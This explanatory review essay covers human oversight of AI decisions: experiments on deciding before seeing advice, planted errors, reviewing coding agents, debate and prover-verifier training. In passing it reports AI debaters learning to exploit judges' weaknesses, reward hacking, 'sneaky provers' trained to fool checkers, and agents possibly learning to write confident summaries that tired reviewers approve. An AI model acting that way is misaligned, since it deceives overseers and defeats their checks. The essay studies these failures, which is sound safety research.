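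The three forcing procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't both got better at spotting the right ingredient, but those who enjoy it benefited more on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement.

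Later experiments have had mixed results. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Officials see its rating first, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. In the first experiment, 150 people judged defendants in three criminal cases, and in the third the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Across the two experiments, wrong advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before judging.

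Part of that result is unsurprising, because advice can't affect a judgement that someone has already recorded. For oversight, the harder test is whether people stick to a correct judgement after the AI contradicts it. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. People who made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's assessment and another afterwards were the most accurate.

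Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues call Green and Chen's gain marginal, and the professionals in their own study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), reacted differently. The researchers asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who decided before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their own answers. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first didn't take any longer.

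In signal detection terms, that looks more like a shift in criterion than better sensitivity. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so agreeing with it more often should have helped the group that saw its answers immediately. That group improved only slightly because it also adopted the AI's errors. The order made little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life.

Some tests of these procedures have found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Deciding first did not help in the heart-sound experiment either.

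Having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer preserves their independent judgement, which is valuable when a skilled reviewer works with a mediocre system. If the system is much more accurate than the reviewer, deciding first may mainly encourage the reviewer to defend mistakes. The procedure can also be used to measure reliance, whether or not it improves decisions. Researchers already use the same sequence for this, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the Judge-Advisor System. A hospital that records first and final answers and later learns the truth can count how often its doctors abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones.

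The first answer should probably include an option to say "unsure". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy brought some of those answers back, but people still gave far fewer of them than when no AI was available. A reviewer who has doubts may therefore need to record them before the recommendation appears.

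### Showing how reliable the AI is

A confidence score should show the reviewer when to look harder. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which showing a model's confidence brought people's trust closer to what the model deserved. That doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. In one condition tested by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI showed its confidence whenever it was unsure, and people did no better than with the explanation alone.

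More detailed displays can have the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice broken down by the type of input it came from, with and without written explanations. The displays changed how often people followed correct advice, but did not detectably help them override wrong advice. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Even if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, their accuracy was at least 11 percentage points lower than if they had accepted all the advice.

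A record of how the system has performed on similar cases could be more useful than its stated confidence, because a system can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Reviewers who disagree with the system also need to know how accurate it is on that kind of case, and the record would show them. But it is hard to collect enough cases. If the software was right about 18 of the last 20 patients over 80 who take blood thinners, its accuracy was 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 right out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%, but by the time a hospital has seen 200 such patients, the vendor may have replaced the model. If the screen shows "90%" without the number of cases, reviewers may trust the system more than its record justifies.

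### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering without recommending one. For the patient who fell, the system might list her age, the blow to her head and her blood thinners as reasons to scan immediately, and her alertness and lack of a headache as reasons to wait.

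This gives the reviewer no answer to anchor on. It also presents the best case for both sides, which the agent in the coin-flip trial rarely did. But the system still chooses what goes on the lists, and a long list beside a short one can act as an implicit recommendation.

The reviewer also has to combine the evidence, and some reviewers do that worse than the system. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI's answer was the most useful information on the screen for people who could barely spot fake hotel reviews. Evaluative AI makes more sense where reviewers know how to weigh the evidence but might overlook some of it, or where there is no single right answer.

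### Help with the steps before the decision

Zhang's dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), proposes moving the AI's help further from the final answer. Zhang argues that a recommendation gives people a second task on top of the decision, because they have to reason backwards from the answer to check it. Airline pilots told Zhang that they wouldn't trust an AI blindly but didn't want to question every recommendation either. The alternative is to help people reason forwards, for example by gathering information, and to bring in a recommendation only near the end, if at all.

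*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot faced three emergencies and used a table of nearby airports to choose where to divert. One group had only the table. A second also received AI recommendations once the emergency began. A third instead had coloured hints about possible problems at each airport, both before and during the emergency. A fourth had both the recommendations and the hints.

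In the last emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the AI recommended Hanover. The AI did not account for traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also be heading to Hanover.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The group given recommendations did significantly worse than the group given only the table (p = 0.02). Zhang concludes that continuous hints are better than recommendations, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Applying the researchers' own test gives a p-value of about 0.30 for recommendations versus hints and about 0.16 for recommendations versus the combined version.

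The hints could mislead too. They marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, which was one of the better choices. Pilots knew that the runways were safe, yet many found the red hard to ignore. Colour can therefore still steer people even if the designer removes the recommendation.

The plain table was the safest version in that emergency. But in another emergency, an engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with only the table. Pilots given recommendations decided no faster than those given hints, perhaps because they had to check the recommendations.

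In the interviews, seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the figures included, such as whether the flight time covered the approach to the airport. Far fewer asked how the AI worked. One pilot also described a crew's version of deciding first, in which a captain avoids naming a preferred airport until the first officer has spoken, because the first officer might simply agree.

Another form of process support is to have people reflect as they go. *First Impressions* cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

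### Sending people only some of the cases

All of these procedures take effort, and nobody can keep that up for hundreds of routine cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer themselves, which they afterwards described as inefficient. They then came up with ways to choose which answers to check, such as picking the ones that decided whether a student passed.

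Choosing carefully which scans to review can turn a harmful review into a useful one. The reviewer in the earlier example checked all 1,000 scans, overturning 5% of the AI's right answers and correcting 30% of its wrong ones, which lowered the number of correct decisions from 900 to 885.

Now suppose the hospital sends the reviewer only the 200 scans on which the software is least certain, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The reviewer wrongly changes 7 of the 140 right answers and corrects 18 of the 60 wrong ones, which brings the total to 911 right answers. With the same habits, the reviewer now improves on the software. If the hospital had picked the 200 scans at random, they would have contained about 20 errors, and the reviewer would have wrongly changed 9 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones.

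So the gain depends on whether the software's uncertainty predicts its errors and whether the reviewer performs as well on the selected scans, which may also be harder for people. In this example, the reviewer would have to correct at least 7 of the 60 errors, about 12%, to break even.

Nobody reviews the other 40 errors, because the software gave those wrong answers with fairly high confidence. A hospital that reviews only uncertain cases will never learn about them. Checking a small random sample of the remaining cases would show how common these errors are, even if it caught few of them in time.

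### Planting known errors

A reviewer who rarely sees mistakes gets little practice at catching them, and the employer has little evidence of whether the reviewer can. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose testing reviewers by planting known errors in an AI's output. If a reviewer misses them, the employer can offer a break, a different task or more training.

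If the software is right 99% of the time, the doctor in the earlier example encounters about one error in a five-day week. Planting one error a day would raise that to about six. The hospital would also have to withdraw each planted error before it affected a patient's treatment.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often one person catches them. If a doctor catches 6 out of 10, the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, the range shrinks to about 50% to 70%, but planting 100 errors at one per working day takes 20 weeks. Pooling results across a department would show much sooner whether vigilance was falling, but not which doctors had become less vigilant.

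The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A false mark on a healthy scan tests whether the doctor rejects wrong flags, but the screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment had trouble with cancers that the AI had not flagged. The hospital should also watch for overrides of correct recommendations, because doctors who expect planted errors may reject more recommendations in general. That would raise the catch rate without making them better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

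Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking ordinary behaviour, such as whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that their employer measures review time can also leave a case open while doing something else.

### Training and practice without AI

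Warnings are the easiest form of training to give, but they may do little while people are using the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the simulated AI was wrong about one particular type of sample. People who used it after a warning misclassified 32% of those samples, compared with 35% for people who used it without a warning and 4% for people who had no AI. The warning made more difference in the next phase, when everyone worked without the AI. It reduced, but did not eliminate, the tendency to repeat the AI's mistake. The error rate on those samples was 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for those who had not, and 6% for those who had never used the AI.

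Practice with feedback did somewhat better in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The trial of doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI could not show whether the course had helped.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The colonoscopy studies disagree about how much skill doctors lose, so it isn't clear how much practice they need. If the hospital later confirms the correct diagnoses, the sessions also give it a current baseline for work without AI and show each doctor whether their own accuracy has changed. Participants in the heart-sound experiment didn't have that information when they began to doubt themselves.

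### Reviewing agents and long streams of output

An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it produces anything to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee agents that write code. The developers did much of this oversight before the agent started. They listed actions it must never take, such as deleting certain files, then agreed a plan with it and divided the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because redirecting an agent halfway through seldom helped. One developer had to stop and start again with a new prompt.

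Most of the discussion was about checking the finished code, which developers found hard because they hadn't written it. They relied on four shortcuts: assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming, and trusting the agent in areas they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

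Some of these shortcuts are sensible. Reading a test result is much quicker than reading the code, and a good test can expose an error that a tired reader would miss. But developers often had the agent write the tests too, so the same misunderstanding could end up in both the code and the tests. Trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know well is riskier, because the developer is least likely to notice a mistake there.

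The interviews took place in mid-2025, 12 of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most had given their agents fairly small tasks. The developers described their own practices, and no one measured how many errors they caught. Still, their habit of dividing up the work has some experimental support. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which breaking a data analysis into subgoals and assumptions that people could edit made it easier to verify and steer the results.

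Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. People approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and they lose skill because the agent does the work. They also warn that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents may learn from careless approvals to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

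That last step is a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

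The paper's remedies include having reviewers make their own decision first, take breaks, and pause before consequential actions to answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" It also suggests that agents finish a unit of work before presenting all the changes together, so that reviewers are interrupted less often and can judge related actions side by side. The paper collects and adapts these ideas but doesn't test them.

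Reviewers also have to care about the work, and a better interface can only partly help with that. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

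In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes. The tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which chats to review and a page for sharing interesting chats with each other. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback. The tutors liked seeing their feedback take effect but wanted this to happen continuously. They had also been giving contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, a problem that no interface change could fix.

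The study measured how the work felt but not how many errors the tutors caught, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. A filter that makes the job more interesting could even weaken the check if people choose entertaining chats over risky ones. In the earlier grading workshops, some participants said they focused on the tests that were easiest or most fun to check.

### A redesigned triage screen

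In this example, the department uses the program that estimates the risk of a bleed from a patient's record to decide who gets a head scan immediately and who can wait a few hours. The program recommends an immediate scan when the risk is above 20%. The current screen shows the patient's name, the risk, the recommendation and a button to accept it. The table shows one possible replacement, with the items in the order the reviewer sees them.

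| Order | What the reviewer sees or does | Failure it should prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives cases near the 20% line, cases of kinds the program often gets wrong, and a random sample of the rest | Fatigue and needless overrides | Proposed; the arithmetic favours it if the selection finds errors |
| 2 | Reads the facts of the case and asks the patient about medication | Having nothing to compare the score with | Experiments support showing context; asking the patient is a proposal |
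| 3 | Answers "scan now", "can wait" or "unsure", with a confidence rating | Anchoring and hidden doubt | Mixed experimental results; the "unsure" option is a proposal |
| 4 | Sees evidence for each option, with a mark on every fact the program used | One-sided arguments, missing inputs and counting facts twice | Proposed here; similar hints gave pilots no clear protection |
| 5 | Sees the recommendation, with the program's recent record on similar patients and the number of cases | Trusting an overall or out-of-date accuracy figure | Mixed results for confidence scores; the record by type of patient is a proposal |
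| 6 | Gives a final answer, with equal effort to accept or reject; a colleague sees unresolved disagreements | Accepting to avoid extra work | An experiment supports equalising effort; the colleague is a proposal |
| 7 | Learns the scan result later, and whether the case contained a planted error | Confidence that drifts from real accuracy, and loss of vigilance | Some experiments support feedback; planted errors are a proposal |

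The 82-year-old's blood thinners are missing from her record, and the program puts her risk at 14% and recommends waiting. A nurse using the current screen sees a low number and has no particular reason to question it. With the new screen, the nurse learns about the drugs from the patient and answers "scan now" before seeing the recommendation. The evidence shown afterward doesn't mention blood thinners, so the nurse can see why the program's recommendation differs and has a good reason to overrule it.

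The screen should also help when the nurse has missed something. If the record does list the drugs but the nurse overlooks them and answers "can wait", step 4 shows them as evidence for scanning. The nurse can then change the answer because of a fact about the patient, not merely because the program recommends it.

Some patients can't wait for seven steps. If the program estimates a very high risk, the alert should appear immediately, because the delay could do more harm than an unnecessary early scan. In those cases, the department would lose the nurse's independent judgement and might order more early scans than it needs.

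Nobody has tested this combination, and its parts could interfere with each other. A nurse who has committed to an answer in step 3 may read the evidence in step 4 as support for it. The department could test the combination by randomly assigning shifts to the old screen or the new one. Every patient eventually gets a scan, so the department would learn which recommendations were right. It could then compare how often nurses corrected wrong recommendations, how often they overturned right ones, and how long patients with a bleed waited.

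## Decisions the reviewer cannot judge even with the context

The nurse in the triage example caught the program's mistake because the patient could supply the missing fact and the nurse knew what it meant. But a doctor may read the whole record of a patient with a rare set of symptoms, ask every sensible question, and still be unable to tell whether the AI's diagnosis is right. The doctor can defer to the AI anyway, or ask it for something easier to check than the diagnosis.

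### The case for deferring

If a system is much more accurate than its reviewer, overriding it usually does harm. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases when they had textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they didn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

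Suppose a physician with the 36% record reviews the system's diagnoses in 1,000 cases as hard as these, and their errors are independent. A physician who always insisted on their own diagnosis would correct 61 of the system's errors and introduce 531 new ones. If the two tended to make the same errors, the ratio would be even worse. By the condition from the first section, this physician would improve on the system only if they were about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one.

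The physicians worked without specialist colleagues, and a simulation can't show whether patients would have done better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. The simulation also compared physicians with the system, so it doesn't show how many of the system's errors they would catch as reviewers. But the 47-point gap is large enough that a doctor facing such a case alone would need a good reason to overrule the system.

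Not understanding how an AI works may not be a good enough reason to avoid relying on it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but it also presents what its author considers the best objection, from the philosopher Alex John London. The objection is that if doctors can rely on a drug because trials show that it works, they can rely on an opaque AI because tests show that it is usually right. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium helps people with mental illness. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites estimates that doctors can't explain every symptom in biomedical terms for as many as two in three patients.

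*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives a general, philosophical version of this argument. It defends *computational reliabilism*, the view that people can justifiably trust a computer simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, even if they can't follow it. It lists four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, tests of whether the results hold when the model changes, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

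*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and uses an example to show why a high test score isn't enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to separate people who were wanted or convicted from people with no convictions. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was 0.954. Durán treats this as roughly 95% accuracy, though the two measures differ. He denies that the score justified believing anyone to be a criminal, because a face is no basis for that belief. On his account, a reliable method must also fit with established science and withstand scrutiny by competent researchers.

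There is a statistical reason to agree with him. About two in five of the photos showed people who were wanted or convicted, a far higher share than on an ordinary street. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and it screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It will flag 95 of the criminals and 495 other people, so 84% of the people it flags will not be criminals.

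### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Unlike lithium, which is the same substance for every patient, AI systems change, and so do the conditions they work in. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several such changes. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts reach the model in a new format. The local population may change. A celebrity may announce a rare illness, after which many more people ask doctors about it. In each case, the model receives data unlike its training data, and its accuracy may fall.

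Developers can retrain the model, but the updated version may give a different diagnosis for a patient who is identical in every relevant respect to one seen last month. Two hospitals that update their copies separately may also get different diagnoses for such patients. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and a doctor who can't follow either version can't tell why they differ. Hatherley cites research in which updates caused sharp drops in the joint accuracy of people and AI, because users had learned when to trust the old version.

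Hatherley also objects to the rule that whoever is more reliable should decide. A system may be more accurate than doctors across the whole population but less accurate for the local community, a minority group or patients with a particular disease, and it isn't always obvious which comparison matters. Suppose 5% of patients have a rare blood disorder, and software is right for 70% of them and 97% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still nearly 96%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time in both groups should defer to the software for most patients but not for those with the disorder.

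A system can also be accurate about a different question from the one the doctor is asking. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals normally sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld that care from patients whose lives depended on it.

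Some decisions depend on values as well as facts. An accurate prediction that a patient has a 5% chance of surviving doesn't settle whether several more weeks on a ventilator are worthwhile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that disputes over ending treatment often arise because families don't know whether doctors think the treatment is hopeless or are rationing it. An opaque prediction could make that worse, although the paper allows that greater accuracy might compensate. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts that doctors often act without knowing how a treatment works, but argues that fairness in allocating medical resources requires explanations.

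The review of arguments about explainability concludes that fairness rules out opaque systems that act alone, but not those with a human in the loop. However, a doctor who can't judge the recommendation can't give the family a better reason for it than the system could. Human involvement makes the decision fairer only if the doctor can contribute something, such as knowledge of what the patient would have wanted.

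*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people need practical judgement even when they can't see how a system works. The paper is mainly about the military. For example, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but take no account of the fact that he is bathing, which might make a human hesitate to shoot. On this view, people remain responsible for the results even when machines take over the tasks.

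Wood and Rebera conclude that, by default, commanders should not use opaque systems unless they clearly improve the situation. They also treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. A commander who can handle the current threats but not a second front might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles so she can keep her attention for harder decisions. This is more useful than asking her to review every interception, which nobody could do in time.

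Wood and Rebera are less convincing about what people can do that machines can't. They argue that if human sensitivity to a situation could be written down as rules, developers would probably have programmed it already. But neural networks learn from examples without anyone writing the rules, so they might still acquire a similar sensitivity. Wood and Rebera also hope that operators can get to know an opaque system as a handler knows an animal, and so sense when it is near its limits. The heart-sound experiment gives little support for this hope, since few participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, though they had worked with it for only 40 recordings.

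### Deferring for a reason

A doctor who defers to a system because of good evidence about it has judged that its recommendation is probably right, although that judgement rests on the system's record and not on the patient's symptoms. The record needs to cover the version now in use, patients like this one and the question the doctor is asking. This doctor would stop deferring after learning that the vendor had replaced the model, while a doctor who defers blindly would keep approving its recommendations.

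The doctor's own opinion is still worth keeping. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people add the AI's output to their other reasons, give it substantial weight and keep reassessing how reliable the AI is. It rejects the view that an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons.

The earlier example of a doctor who is right 80% of the time and software that is right 96% of the time shows the benefit of keeping one's own view. On a yes/no question with independent errors, the software is right in 99% of the cases where the two agree and 86% of those where they disagree. A doctor who discards their own view will assume 96% every time, while one who keeps it will know that the software is more than three times as likely as usual to be wrong when they disagree. They will still usually accept its answer, but can order another test.

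Someone also has to check whether the system's past accuracy still holds, which requires cases with confirmed answers. Suppose a hospital checks 100 such cases and investigates if it finds eight or more errors. If the software is still right 96% of the time, the hospital has about a 5% chance of investigating needlessly. If accuracy has fallen to 90%, it has about a 79% chance of detecting the drop. Reviewers can't confirm the answers in cases they are unable to judge, so the answers have to come from later tests or from what happens to the patients.

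### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but few people could quickly find those two factors from 8,051 alone. Researchers who study *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, look for ways to make the answers to other tasks easier to check than to find.

One way to help the reviewer is to split the AI's answer into separate claims. Suppose an AI reads a 600-page medical record and concludes that a drug is damaging the patient's liver. It could support this with four claims: the patient's liver tests were normal on 1 March, she started the drug on 3 March, the tests were abnormal on 10 March, and she took no other new drugs in between. A doctor who would never have suspected the drug can look up each of the first three claims in seconds.

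The fourth claim is harder, because the doctor would have to search the whole record to confirm there was no other drug. Splitting an answer into parts makes the stated claims easier to check, but it doesn't help the doctor notice omissions. Errors also accumulate across the parts. If an answer has 50 parts and each check is 99% reliable, the chance that all 50 checks are right is about 61%, assuming mistakes are independent. Someone still has to decide whether the parts, if true, support the conclusion.

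A second AI can help the reviewer by pointing to the part of a decision most likely to be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The AI critics sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

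### A critic's objection, step by step

Elasky and colleagues tested a procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer, and a weaker model judges it. A simple programming problem, invented here, illustrates how the judge can benefit.

1. The task is to write a program that takes a list of numbers and finds the largest total of any run of neighbouring numbers. A run must contain at least one number.
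2. The first model writes a program that looks sensible. It keeps a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and reports the highest total so far, starting from zero.
3. The critic disagrees with the solution and gives a test. For the list −3, −1, −2, it claims, the program reports 0, which is wrong.
4. The judge works through that one list. The possible runs have totals of −3, −1, −2, −4, −3 and −6, so the right answer is −1. The program does report 0.
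5. The judge rejects the program.

The judge didn't need to trust the critic or know how to write the program. If the critic had claimed that the program fails on 2, −5, 4, the judge would have found that the program correctly reports 4 and dismissed the objection. The procedure is less informative when the critic finds no error, because the critic may have missed one.

The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw the first model's answer and its defence of that answer, but no criticism. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 is

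F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, *FP* the number of times the judge wrongly gave it, and *FN* the number of times the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

| Task | Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
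|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings. With simpler instructions, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but was still significant. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, so a judge can benefit from criticism on problems it mostly can't solve.

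In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, while rejecting about as many right ones as before. The judges had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas general scepticism would have made them reject more of both. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first objection brought no measurable improvement.

In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had commented on it, and accepted the criticism without verifying it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it outperforms the judge and the judge verifies its claims. This is plausible, but it rests on five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The judges were also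 AI models, though a tired person might accept a critic's objection without checking it too.

### Debate before a human judge

In a full debate, two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge only has to settle the points in dispute. A model arguing alone may give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, with nobody to contradict it.

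*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

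Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). When a single AI argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected more people than it misled, but the final score was only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The percentages would fit 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. If there were 92 judges, the 95% interval around the final score is about 47% to 67%, which includes guessing.

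Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but their result is no evidence of this. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0. The best human result came from groups in which members' votes had different weights. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges responded less consistently. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068). When several copies of the same model discussed a case, those in the minority switched from the right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. This pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. An organisation that replaces a human judge with a panel of identical AIs may therefore lose the right answer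 even when some members start with it.

Earlier research helps explain why debate works in some experiments and not others. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in experiments with a hidden text came from finding evidence, not from better checking. If so, debate worked partly by showing the judge the task context.

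Researchers also use debate to train models, rewarding whichever side persuades the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 experiment by Wells and others improved accuracy in mathematics this way, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another experiment, by Kenton and others, reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Debate was the most successful of four oversight games in a 2025 comparison cited by Elasky and colleagues, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised AI became stronger relative to its supervisor.

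### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write answers that others find easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024) did this with school mathematics problems, and found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to follow. To avoid this, Kirchner and Chen trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful prover" learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky prover" learned to write wrong ones that would fool it.

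People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the training had used only a small model as the checker, but they judged the sneaky prover's less accurately. The training made correct solutions clearer and wrong ones more deceptive, so it helps reviewers only if the model they end up using behaves like the helpful prover.

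Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can also make it less accurate, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The translations became more legible without any loss of accuracy, but people have not yet tested how much easier they are to check.

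### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a reader can rely on an argument without following it if a computer has checked it. Mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean so precisely that a computer can check every step, even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI has now made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers this way.

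A reader can skip a proof that Lean has checked, but still has to read the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. If someone entered it in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", the statement would be false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as well formed, although nobody could prove it.

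A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote "two odd numbers" by mistake, the statement would be trivially true, since any even number greater than 2 is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly confirm the proof, and a reader who saw only the confirmation might think that someone had proved Goldbach's conjecture.

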